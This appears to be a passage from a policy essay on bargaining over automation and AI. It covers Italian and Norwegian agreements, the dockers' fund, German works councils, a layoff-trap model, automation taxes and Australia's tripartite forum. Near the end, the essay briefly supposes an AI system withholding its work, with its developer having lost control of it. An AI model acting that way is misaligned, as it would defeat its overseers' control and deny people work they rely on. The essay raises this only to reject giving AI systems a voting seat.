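- Unions kept the right to bargain in individual companies as well as nationally, which employers had opposed. Company-level rises had to come from better productivity or performance.
- If a national contract had expired, workers received part of the rise in prices after three months, and a larger part after six.
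- Workers would elect two-thirds of the members of new workplace bodies. The unions that had signed the industry's contract would appoint the rest.

The confederations signed only after workers had approved the terms in a referendum. Inflation fell to about 2 per cent by the late 1990s, and Italy qualified for the euro, which Musso describes as one of the aims of the agreements.

Workers gave up a lot under the protocol. In 1994 the metalworkers renewed their contract within the guidelines and without a strike, even though profits were growing considerably. Average real wages in Italy were no higher in 2020 than in 1990. Weak productivity growth explains much of this, but the protocol also contained no mechanism to make employers invest the profits they gained from wage restraint.

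### Norway's data agreements

A wage pact can leave the choice of technology entirely to employers, as the Saltsjöbaden agreement did. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union tried to gain a say in such choices. It worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how planned computer systems would affect its members and what they could ask for instead.

Local "data agreements" followed, and in 1975 the national union and employers' confederations signed a general one. Employers had to tell workers about new computer systems during planning, in language a non-specialist could understand. Workers could elect their own representative for data questions, who had access to the documents and training to understand them. In the Bedaux dispute, by contrast, Italian unions had argued over a timing system that was already in use.

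Similar projects began in Sweden and Denmark. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the fear that computers would replace workers or make their skills unnecessary. One Scandinavian project with newspaper printers set out to design page-layout software as a tool for skilled typesetters. According to the paper, having influence over how firms introduced new technology made workers less resistant to it.

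The agreements gave workers information and a right to discuss it, but no general veto, and management could still go ahead if the two sides disagreed. The method later spread around the world as "participatory design", often without a union behind it. According to research cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, users of AI systems usually join the design process only after developers have made the main technical decisions.

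### How the dockers sold their work rules

Dockers on the US West Coast made a more explicit trade. Their union, the ILWU, had built up rules on how many men worked in a gang, how heavy a load could be and how often men had to handle the same cargo. These rules protected jobs but made it pointless for employers to buy better equipment.

In 1959 the employers paid 1.5 million dollars into a fund while both sides studied how much labour new methods would save. They found this too hard to measure, so in October 1960 they agreed on a fixed price instead. The employers would pay 5 million dollars a year for five and a half years, bringing the total to 29 million, and in return could drop most of the old rules and bring in machines.

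The money paid for three things:

- a lump sum or monthly payments, worth 7,920 dollars, for men who retired after 25 years
- benefits for men who died or became disabled before retirement
- a guaranteed minimum income if machines left too little work

Fully registered dockers also could not lose their jobs to the new methods. Productivity rose quickly, and employers saved far more than they had paid. Trade grew so much that the union never needed the income guarantee. In 1966 registered men shared the unused money, about 13 million dollars.

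With hindsight, the dockers accepted too little money for giving up their work rules, because neither side had foreseen how much labour shipping containers would save. In 1971 they began a strike that lasted more than four months, partly over container work. A fixed payment gives workers certainty, but employers keep any gain beyond what both sides expected. Paying workers a share of measured savings would let them benefit from unexpected gains too, if the two sides could agree on how to measure the savings.

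The agreement also left out men with only partial registration. They did much of the same work but had no guarantee and no share of the fund.

### What German works councils do when robots arrive

German law gives workers a standing role in decisions about automation. In any plant with at least five permanent employees, they can elect a works council, which is separate from the union. The employer must consult the council about new technology and needs its agreement on matters such as working hours and electronic monitoring. The council can oppose dismissals, and a labour court decides if the employer insists. The council cannot call strikes. About 41 per cent of German employees had a works council in 2015.

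Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, tested whether works councils make a difference when a plant first adopts robots. They followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, and matched each worker in a plant that adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in a plant without robots. Either both plants in a pair had a works council or neither did, so they could compare the estimated effect of robots in plants with a council to the effect in plants without one.

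Workers in plants with councils were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs when robots arrived. This is a large effect, since only about 12 per cent of production workers left their plant within three years. Pay for older workers and those in routine manual jobs was about 3.5 per cent higher than it would have been without a council, mainly because the councils prevented cuts.

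Works councils did not slow the adoption of robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in these plants than in plants without councils, and the gap widened to about 15 points when plants introduced robots.

Findeisen and colleagues think a works council makes the firm bear some of the cost of displacing workers, so a robot that would save only a little money is no longer worth buying. Olson's argument is similar, except that in Findeisen and colleagues' account the employer has to consider losses to others.

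Plants with councils may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, such as better management. The councils mattered most where workers were easiest to replace, because firms kept their staff with or without a council where replacements were hard to find.

Evidence from elsewhere in Europe supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, by Burdin and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces that found more advanced technology where employees had representatives. It also compares Italian firms just above and just below the size at which representation rules apply, and finds signs that representation increases investment. In a related paper by Burdin, the link between representation and robots came mainly from countries where unions and employers set wages centrally. Workplace representatives there may have less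 reason to argue about pay and more time for training, hours and job design.

Giving workers seats on company boards does not seem to deter investment either. Germany stopped requiring certain companies founded after August 1994 to give workers a third of the seats, but kept the rule for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded on either side of that date. Those with worker directors had 40 to 50 per cent more capital in the long run, but paid about the same wages. A minority of board seats is therefore a poor substitute for a union if the aim is higher pay.

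Fiat ran into trouble when it automated without its workers' advice. After defeating its unions in a 35-day strike in 1980, it built a highly automated engine plant that worked well at first, then rebuilt its Cassino assembly plant on similar lines. According to Locke and Baccaro, Fiat planned to make 1,800 cars a day at Cassino but was making only 760 at the end of 1988. Workers had to break the official rules to keep production going. Managers concluded that machines alone could not give them flexibility or quality, and brought the unions into joint committees at their next new plant. A union might not have prevented the mistake, but people on the line understood problems that the planners had missed.

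### Who pays for protecting current workers

The most serious objection to these bargains is that they protect people who have jobs at the expense of those who do not. *Unions and Automation Risk* supports this objection. Automation can lead firms to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but the study found no such increase where a union was present. The German results on job retention do not refute the objection, because they cover only people already working in the plant.

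Unions can also speed up the automation they want to control. Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, used changes in the tax treatment of Norwegian union members to isolate the effect of membership. Unions raised the relative pay of workers in routine jobs, which led employers to want fewer such workers. The unions also influenced staffing directly, not only through wages.

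At national level the evidence is more favourable. Denk and colleagues found that unemployment among women, young people and the low-skilled was no higher in coordinated systems than in decentralised ones, and often lower. However, countries where agreements covered more workers tended to have lower employment overall and more temporary jobs. Olson's argument suggests that a national union may look after outsiders better than a workplace union would, but it does not always do so.

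### Conditions for a workable bargain

Labour's ability to refuse matters even after a pact is in force. In 1994 the Italian government tried to cut pensions without the unions' consent. More than three million people demonstrated in October, and over a million marched in Rome in November. The government dropped the plan, and its successor negotiated a new one with the unions. German works councils cannot strike, so they depend on legal rights. The International Federation of Robotics' *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* reports that robots make work safer where worker representation is strong, but not where works councils have only a right to consultation.

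Wide coverage also matters, though it need not be national. The dockers' agreement covered one trade, but it applied at every port on the coast, so no port could undercut the others. Such coverage is becoming harder to maintain. Union membership in OECD countries fell from about a third of employees in the mid-1980s to about a sixth three decades later, and Kjellberg (2025) finds considerable declines even in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Automation may be part of the cause. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Colantone and Stanig, 2025) argues that industrial robots have weakened unions in western Europe. Unions may therefore need to bargain over automation early, while they still have enough members to bargain effectively.

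Unions and employers also need figures they both trust. In Ireland, a council of unions, employers and officials agreed on an analysis of the economy before each round of talks. Italy's postwar wage indexation used a price index under union control, while Confindustria had helped design the index used under fascism, so in each case the other side had good reason to suspect the numbers. Norway's data agreements were meant to solve the same problem inside the firm by giving workers the plans and someone trained to read them.

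Finally, somebody has to compensate the people who lose. In Sweden the state paid for retraining and moving, and in Ireland it offered tax cuts. On the West Coast employers paid into the fund before they knew how many jobs the machines would replace. Public money is more flexible because it can reach people outside the firm or the union, but it may run out in a crisis, when workers need it most.

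## Why firms might automate too fast, and what a binding agreement could change

Most of the democratic bargains over machines settled who would pay for them but did not limit how many machines firms could install. Even German works councils did not slow robot adoption. Automation pacing, which limits how fast employers replace human work with machines or AI, would go further and so needs a stronger justification. If firms already automate at the speed that suits society, a limit only wastes money.

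Some economists think that firms left alone will automate too fast. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) make the argument most relevant to agreements between firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, they argue that firms that dismiss workers also deprive one another of customers.

### Each firm keeps the saving and shares the loss

The model describes an industry of N identical firms. A worker can do each task for a wage, or AI can do it for less. Three other quantities matter:

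- s is what a firm saves when AI takes over a task.
- ℓ is what the whole industry loses in sales because the dismissed worker has less to spend.
- k measures how fast it gets harder to fit AI into the work. Firms start with the easiest tasks, and each further one costs more to integrate.

The firms sell the same product at the same price and split the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps all of s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales, while its rivals bear the rest. It goes on automating until one more task would gain it nothing:

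s − ℓ/N − k × share of tasks automated = 0

This gives the rate each firm chooses:

chosen rate = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

jointly best rate = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

The difference is the over-automation gap:

gap = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI can do the same task for 30, so s is 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of the income dismissed workers lose. The industry loses 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 in sales for each dismissed worker, so ℓ is 35. Suppose also that k is 100 and there are ten firms.

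Each firm counts only 3.5 of the 35 in lost sales and automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks. The jointly best rate is 35 per cent, which is 31.5 percentage points lower. These values are illustrations, not estimates for any real industry.

The owners lose from this as well as the workers. A firm with 100 jobs makes 116 more in profit than before AI if every firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, but 613 more if every firm stops at 35 per cent. Workers' total income, including benefits and pay from new jobs, falls by 47 per cent in the first case and 24.5 per cent in the second.

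Foreseeing the problem does not stop firms from automating too fast, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. If one firm stopped automating at 35 per cent while the other nine went on to 66.5 per cent, its profits would be 380 lower than before AI. It would lose sales because of layoffs at the other firms, and give up much of the saving that could have offset that loss.

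Competition widens the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the jointly best rate. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss of sales, while the gap is 17.5 points with two firms and almost 35 with a hundred. Cheaper AI raises both rates equally, so the gap stays the same. But if AI also produces more per task than a worker, the gap widens, because each firm automates further to win customers from the others, even though none gains customers when they all do it.

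The jointly best rate is best only for the owners. Workers lose income with every task automated, so their best rate in this model is zero. Even a planner who weighted profits twice as heavily as workers' income would allow no automation in the example. Employers and workers who accepted the model would agree that 66.5 per cent was too high, but they would still have to bargain over a rate between zero and 35 per cent.

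### Remedies that barely change the decision

Some popular remedies do not change a firm's incentive to automate. A universal basic income pays people the same whether or not they lose their jobs, so it supports sales but does not make automating another task less profitable. A profits tax takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates, so the most profitable rate of automation does not change. Both could still help people who lose their jobs.

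Sharing profits with workers reduces automation slightly. If every firm in the example gave all its profits to its workers, the automation rate that firms choose would fall from 66.5 to 63.6 per cent. The effect is small because workers would spend half of the money on other industries' products and most of the rest at rival firms.

A union can achieve more by bargaining for severance pay. If every firm paid 20 to each worker it dismissed, the saving per task would fall to 50 and some of the lost spending would return. Firms would then automate 47.5 per cent of their tasks. But a union that bargains with one employer has no reason to bring up other firms' lost sales. In the model, those losses fall on the other firms' owners, who are not part of the talks.

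### Why firms could not simply agree

Suppose M of the N firms agree to choose the rate that maximises their combined profit. They count M/N of the lost sales and choose:

agreed rate = (s − Mℓ/N) ÷ k

Six of the ten firms in the example would choose 49 per cent. The table shows what happens to a firm with 100 jobs, compared with its position before AI.

| Agreement | Tasks automated | Change in profit | Workers' income compared with before |
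|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | +116 | 53.5% |
| Six firms | 49% in the six, 66.5% in the other four | +270 for the six, +484 for the other four | 60.8% across the industry |
| All ten firms | 35% | +613 | 75.5% |

The six firms do better than they would without an agreement, but the four outsiders do better still, because they benefit from the six firms' restraint without restraining themselves. Each of the six would gain by leaving. If one left, the remaining five would raise their rate to 52.5 per cent, and the firm that left would earn 361 more than before AI instead of 270 more.

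Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why a voluntary agreement among all the firms would not form or last:

1. **It does not enforce itself.** A member gains by breaking the agreement whether or not the others keep it.
2. **The harm is spread too widely.** Every firm takes a little from every other, so no two of them have enough at stake to negotiate over it.
3. **Rivals cannot see the automation rate.** It depends on how a firm organises its own work, so other firms cannot check whether it is keeping to a contract.
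4. **Automation is hard to undo.** Threatening to retaliate later does little good once a firm has spent the money and dismissed the staff, and firms that wait lose customers in the meantime.

They conclude that only a tax on automation would correct the problem, but the five other remedies they compare it with do not include a legal limit on automation.

### What binding extension would change

Binding extension, already used for wage agreements, could also apply to a limit on automation. Its effect on automation is inferred from the model and is not one of the paper's results.

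If the law extended a limit of 35 per cent to all ten firms, none would be left outside the agreement. Even the four that had stayed out would gain, earning 613 more than before AI instead of 484, though each would still prefer to be the only exempt firm, which would be worth 1,109. Extending the limit would also make the talks manageable, because an employers' federation could negotiate once for the whole industry.

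The law could punish firms that broke the limit. At 35 per cent, automating one more task is worth 31.5 to a firm, so the expected fine has to be at least that high to deter it. If inspectors caught one breach in five, the fine would have to be about 158 per task, more than the worker's wage. Italian employers who underpaid their workers seldom faced a comparable risk.

Checking compliance would still be difficult. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival firm cannot see, and a labour inspectorate could have the same powers. But payroll records don't show why a firm employs fewer people than last year. A company could let people leave without replacing them, or blame layoffs on weak demand.

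Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes how little anyone can yet measure of AI's effect on layoffs. Existing trackers mostly count layoffs in occupations exposed to AI, which is not direct evidence that AI caused them. Some companies may also exaggerate AI's part in layoffs to hide earlier over-hiring. Several American states and members of Congress have proposed making firms disclose AI-related layoffs. Elected workplace representatives could help, since they can see which tasks have moved to AI.

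A fine also comes too late for people who have already lost their jobs. If firms had to give notice before installing a system, as Norway's data agreements require, the two sides could check the plan while the firm was still able to change it.

A limit on replacing workers is harder to apply to new firms. A company that starts out with AI and a few staff has nobody to dismiss, so it can undercut firms that keep to the limit. An industry that wanted its limit to last would soon ask the government to control who could enter, which is how Italy came to require permits for new factories.

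The power to limit automation could also support a cartel. In the model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so higher sales revenue means higher prices. Holding every firm to 35 per cent automation keeps the price of each unit about 11 higher than it would be at 66.5 per cent. Each firm gives up about 6 per unit in cost savings but gains about 11 in price, so its profits rise. Customers in other industries pay more for the same output.

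Even an honest agreement to protect workers' spending would therefore look much like an agreement to keep prices up, such as the Italian sugar-beet quota. Limiting agreements to automation, and giving customers or a competition authority the right to object, would make it harder for firms to use them to raise prices. Firms would still be tempted, because the higher price is part of what makes it profitable to automate more slowly.

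### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, also conclude that firms automate too fast, but they attribute this to workers' limited ability to borrow rather than to lost customers. When machines take over an occupation, its workers' income falls at first, then partly recovers as they retrain or find other work. Borrowing against future pay would let them spread the loss over many years, but most cannot borrow enough, so they have to cut their spending sharply while their income is low.

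When firms decide to automate, they weigh costs now against profits later at the market interest rate. They ignore that a worker who has run out of savings values money now far more than that rate implies. Slower automation would raise workers' incomes in the years when they need the money most. This argument holds however many firms there are, and even if the government cares only about efficiency, not equality.

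Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. Half of the automation happens within 16 years without intervention, and within 22 under the best policy. The tax on automation that achieves this begins at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

The policy gives workers whose jobs firms automate the equivalent of a 0.80 per cent rise in their consumption, but other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. Society as a whole makes a small gain of 0.20 per cent. The government would have to give the average affected worker about 20,000 dollars in wage supplements to provide the same benefit.

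### Slowing the use of machines, not their invention

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) argues for automating gradually because workers take a long time to change jobs. It estimates that only 2.7 per cent of American workers in routine jobs moved out of them each year. Those workers' incomes fell by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover.

They calculate that a tax of 7.5 to 10 per cent on automation technology would have been worthwhile from 1985 to 1995. It would then have fallen gradually, to 1 per cent by 2020 in the version that ends soonest. The tax would have eliminated the affected workers' losses of 1 to 3 per cent over the whole period.

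They also tested whether slower technical progress would have served those workers better, and found no overall gain. An invented example shows why. Suppose firms could install 100 machines, with savings spread evenly from zero to 20 per machine. A tax of 2 per machine stops firms from installing the ten least useful ones, which would have saved an average of 1 each, so society loses 10. Firms still install the other 90, and the government collects 180 to spend on the people affected.

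If slower progress instead makes every machine cost 2 more to produce, the same ten machines drop out. But the extra 180 spent on the other 90 pays for additional materials and work, and nobody receives it as revenue, so society loses 190 instead of 10.

This result weakens the case for protecting jobs through capability pacing, which limits how fast developers build more powerful models. The calculation leaves out other reasons developers may have to slow down, such as safety. A cap on employers' use of AI is closer to the tax, provided employers can choose which tasks to automate and so give up the least useful automation. Unlike the tax, it raises no public money.

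Lehr and Restrepo would prefer payments to the workers who lose from automation, since these would not interfere with production, but those workers are hard to identify. The American programme for people who lose jobs to foreign trade needs its own bureaucracy to certify them, and its payments rise by less than one cent for every dollar of income lost to trade. A firm and its union, by contrast, usually know whose work a machine has replaced.

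Both studies recommend slowing automation temporarily. A council following them would need to write an end date into the agreement, because firms and workers who benefit from a limit will usually ask to keep it.

### If dismissed workers find good jobs

The layoff argument reverses if people who lose their jobs soon earn more elsewhere. Suppose dismissed workers in the example find jobs that pay 20 per cent more. Each layoff then adds 10 to the industry's sales, but the firm responsible receives only 1 of that 10. Firms therefore automate only 71 per cent of their tasks, when the jointly best rate is 80 per cent. A limit on automation would make things worse, and the right policy would be a subsidy of 9 per automated task.

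Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas admit this possibility but consider it less likely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in pay. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides forecasters of AI's effect on work into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, with too few new jobs to make up for it. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for human work than it removes. A limit makes most sense if the alarmed are right, since slow change gives workers time to adjust without a limit.

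Another possibility is that somebody else spends the money that workers lose. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, which criticises a different AI slump scenario, points out that when income moves from workers to owners, the owners spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that rapid progress would bring remarkable new products that people would want to buy.

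This is a good reply to predictions of a general collapse in spending. It is a weaker reply to the layoff model, which concerns sales in one industry. If owners in the example spent half of their profits on the industry's own products, firms would still automate 63.6 per cent of their tasks. But the model treats money spent in other industries as lost, although it becomes other firms' revenue and may pay for the jobs that dismissed workers need. The model may therefore exaggerate the problem for the economy as a whole. The paper that presents the model argues that it understates the problem, because layoffs in other industries would also reduce spending on this one.

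A parable in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates what the disagreement depends on. The owners in a small economy eat ten fish and ten coconuts a day and want no more. When somebody invents nets that catch fish by themselves, the fishermen switch to harvesting coconuts and may be better off, since fish are now cheap. But if there were no coconuts left to harvest, the owners would not want the extra fish and the workers would have no wages to buy them.

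Governments can also act on spending directly. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find the same problem across a whole economy, where each firm automates to raise its profits and ignores the effect on other firms' sales. If the central bank does nothing, the economy can fall into a slump. If it maintains full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and in time workers consume more than before even though their share of income is smaller.

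They see two obstacles. At first, automation makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Later, interest rates may reach zero, and the central bank could not then cut them further. They suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour to help with both. A government that managed this well would have much less reason to limit automation, and it would not need to know what any single firm had automated.

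### The evidence so far

Nobody has yet tested the layoff model on a real industry. The model assumes one industry, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits during mass layoffs would support it, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They suggest looking for this pattern in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They also say that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show, and that it may remain too small to detect if laid-off workers find new jobs quickly.

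The evidence that AI has displaced many workers is disputed. Young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the Stanford institute SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in those occupations began to decline before ChatGPT appeared, after the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) roughly estimates that in the United States, other sources of demand offset most of what exposed workers lose.

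The studies of borrowing and gradual change have a firmer basis because they use several decades of data on the pay of American workers in routine jobs. Those workers faced a slower change than some people expect from AI. If AI moves faster, the temporary losses could be larger and the case for slowing automation stronger, but neither study shows this directly.

### What delay costs

Automation is one of the main ways an economy produces more per hour of work, and pay depends on that in the long run. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) noted that American labour productivity had grown by only 1.2 per cent a year since 2008, half the rate of the previous 13 years, and argued that the country needed more automation. The figures are old, but the argument still applies to any country where productivity grows slowly. Limiting automation can also keep outdated methods in use, as critics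 of Italy's factory permits warned.

In the layoff example, a limit of 35 per cent makes a firm with 100 jobs give up about 606 in cost savings. Society may lose less than this, depending on what the workers would otherwise have done. The limit wastes their labour if they would have done something useful elsewhere, but society loses little or nothing by keeping them at work if they would have been unemployed. The case for delay is therefore strongest in a slump or in a region with few other employers, and weakest where firms are short of staff.

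### A tax instead of a council

In the example, a tax of 31.5 on each automated task makes every firm choose 35 per cent by itself:

(70 − 31.5 − 3.5) ÷ 100 = 35 per cent

The tax equals the sales that each firm's decision takes from its rivals. It needs no negotiations and gives established firms no vote on their competitors. It also does not have to be exact. A tax half the right size would close half the gap but recover three-quarters of the lost profit, provided the government returned the revenue to the firms. The first reductions from 66.5 per cent are the most valuable, because automating the last few tasks saves so little.

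A government could start by removing the tax advantages that automation already has. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that American taxes favour capital over labour and so encourage too much automation. They estimate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent. South Korea has reduced its tax credit for investment in automation, a reduction often called the first robot tax. A survey, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites research suggesting that this may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

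A tax has some of the same problems as an agreement. The authorities still have to decide what counts as an automated task. A levy on AI use would be easier to measure, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that most of this year's proposals take that form. But such a levy would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing them. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that it would mostly make foreign models more attractive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad, and suggest cooperation between countries or charges at the border. A national agreement among employers would carry the same risk.

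The tax looks better than a council for simply slowing automation. But an agreement can do some things a tax cannot, such as deciding which jobs go first, giving people time to retrain and directing money to workers whose tasks have been automated. The two could also work together, with the tax setting the general pace and the agreement settling the details in each industry.

Employers, however, would prefer the agreement to the tax. A firm with 100 jobs earns 613 more than before AI if a binding agreement holds every firm to 35 per cent. If the government uses the tax instead and keeps the revenue, the same firm pays 1,103 in tax and ends up 490 worse off than before AI. With neither, it earns 116 more than before AI. A believable threat to tax automation would therefore leave employers worse off if they refused an agreement, and so give them a reason to accept a limit they would otherwise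 refuse. The threat of legislation worked in much the same way in Sweden in 1938 and the Netherlands in 1982.

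## Who would bargain: developers, employing firms, workers and governments

A threatened tax can push employers towards an agreement only if somebody can negotiate one. In fascist Italy the parties were easy to identify, because the mill that installed faster looms also employed the weavers. With AI, the developer that builds the model usually doesn't employ the people whose work it takes over. They work for a separate employing firm, such as an insurer, which decides which tasks to hand over. Many of the people affected have no union, and some have not yet started working.

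Nwulu and Adepoju (2026), in *Tripartite Accountability in AI-Driven Workforce Displacement*, call the result a "responsibility vacuum". They cite a review of 245 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found no enforceable standards on disruption to work. Fewer than one in five such guidelines mention international labour standards, according to an International Labour Organization paper covered in Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). Nwulu and Adepoju want employers, workers and governments to accept duties at the same time, but their scheme gives developers no separate role.

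### What each party wants and can withhold

| Party | What it wants | What it can withhold | Who could speak for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Customers, electricity, computing power, freedom to release models | Access to models, knowledge of what the next ones can do, investment | The companies themselves, since few lead the field |
| Employing firms | Lower costs, better output, no disadvantage against rivals | Jobs, training, orders for AI | Employers' confederations |
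| Workers with a union | Secure jobs, a share of the gains, limits on monitoring | Their labour and their help with new systems | The union |
| Workers without a union, freelancers, job-seekers | Work, and time to retrain | Very little as a group | An elected chamber or works council for some, nobody obvious for the rest |
| Governments | Growth, jobs, tax revenue, re-election | Permits, public contracts, subsidies, the legal force of an agreement | Ministers who answer to parliament |

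A developer's bargaining power depends on how easily its customers could switch to another supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that one company may own the cloud computing, the model and the software through which firms use it. Cheaper models and models that anyone can download reduce this power. They would also weaken an agreement with a few leading developers, because an employing firm could switch to a model the agreement did not cover.

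The developer's price affects how much is left for the other parties to share. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a developer can supply AI for the same task at a cost of 10. If the developer charges 30, the employing firm saves 70 and the union can ask for part of that. If the developer has few rivals and charges 80, the firm saves only 20, while the developer makes 70. The union can then get little from the employer, because most of the gain has gone to a company that takes no part in the talks.

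Developers' own staff could put pressure on them. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026) reports that Britain's Communication Workers Union has published an inquiry into AI written with members who build, deploy and evaluate it. These workers could tell a joint body what a system can really do. They might defend a filing clerk's job less reliably, since their pay depends on selling the system.

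Even without striking, workers in employing firms can withhold the help that firms need to make AI useful. Rishworth, speaking as Australia's workplace relations minister, cited London School of Economics research on training at the *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney*. In that research, 93 per cent of workers whose employer had trained them in AI used it in their jobs, compared with just over half of the others. Trained workers saved 11 hours a week and untrained workers saved 5. The difference may be partly because employers trained the people whose work suited AI best. Still, a firm that wants the extra time savings has a reason to keep its staff cooperative.

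That advantage may not last, because the firm needs employees less once they have shown a system how they do their work. Rishworth said that workers must be confident they are not "just training their own replacement". A union would do better to settle job security before the training starts.

Governments also have preferences. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to see what politicians proposed to do about AI and work. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation 2.3 per cent. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did, even after allowing for their ideology. A minister chairing the talks would therefore probably start closer to employers and developers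 than to unions. But AI and work took up less than 1 per cent of speeches even in 2026, so many of these positions may still change.

Governments have the most leverage over developers through data centres, which need land, water and a grid connection. Rishworth said that Australia would prioritise data-centre proposals that invest in training, and suggested minimum amounts of work for apprentices. According to Marciniak, Ireland requires new data centres to supply generation or storage to match their demand. These conditions cover construction workers and electricity, but a government could set similar ones for displaced office staff. It would then hold the kind of power over permits that industrialists captured in Fascist Italy.

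A more speculative proposal would give AI systems their own seat beside labour, capital and the state. AI agents increasingly do the work under discussion and could supply detailed information about it. But a developer trains the system and can retrain it, so the seat would in effect give the developer a second vote. The system also has no wage to lose, and it could withhold its work only if the developer allowed this or had lost control of it. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, somebody independent of the developer should represent those interests. Until then, a joint body could question AI systems as expert witnesses without giving them a vote.

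### The jobs most exposed have few union members

AI threatens many office jobs where unions are weak. According to Johnstone's *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk*, the government report put telemarketing, advertising and accountancy among the occupations most at risk. In the United States, about 10 per cent of employees belonged to a union in 2025, and about 6 per cent of those in the private sector. In finance and in professional and technical services, the share has recently been only 1 or 2 per cent.

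Some exposed workers are better organised. About a third of American public employees, who include many clerks and administrators, belong to a union. Membership matters less where the law extends agreements to a whole industry. Collective agreements cover nearly all French employees, though only about a tenth are union members. A union therefore negotiates minimum terms even for a French bank clerk who never joins one, whereas American bank clerks usually have no union negotiating for them.

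Freelancers often have neither a union nor an employer to negotiate with. Marciniak cites a study which found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI, even those with good records, got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and the main image generators appeared. Competition law can also treat freelancers who agree on their prices as a cartel, although the European Commission relaxed its approach in 2022 for self-employed people who work alone.

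A firm can also automate without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, said hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that use AI most. Younger and older workers had suffered about equally, according to The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026). In Rishworth's early figures for Australia, young graduates did well and growth was slightly slower in the most exposed occupations, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators.

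The harm to newcomers is therefore uncertain, but they would be the easiest people for the bargaining parties to sacrifice. An employer and a union could protect current staff by agreeing to stop recruitment. Of the parties, only the government would have a clear reason to object, because it has to support people who cannot find work.

Even a large union may not be consulted about AI. In The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026), Kevin Callinan, who leads the public-service union Fórsa, complained that Ireland's health service took input from 30 organisations for its AI strategy and that none of them represented workers. Fórsa does not oppose AI outright, so the health service could have consulted it without prompting a refusal.

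### Australia's forum

Australia has a tripartite body for AI at work, the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, in which developers are not a separate party. It held its first ministerial meeting on 29 April 2026 and is due to meet at least three times a year. Human Resources Director's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* listed the main members at the launch as Sally McManus, then secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), and the chief executives of three employers' organisations: the Business Council, the Australian Industry Group and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The head of a skills council run jointly by employers, unions and government is also a member, as Rishworth told the *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*.

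The forum can only advise. The Australian Government's official register, *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*, lists it as a "non-statutory advisory structure", and the minister chairs it. Rishworth said before the first meeting that tripartism "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto".

Its members have some influence over the government's review of whether employment and workplace safety laws, including the rules on redundancy, consultation and surveillance, are adequate for AI. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, the minister's notes for the April meeting asked members to point out gaps in the law and supply case studies. The department planned to consult unions and employers before publishing the results, and the government will decide how to respond to them.

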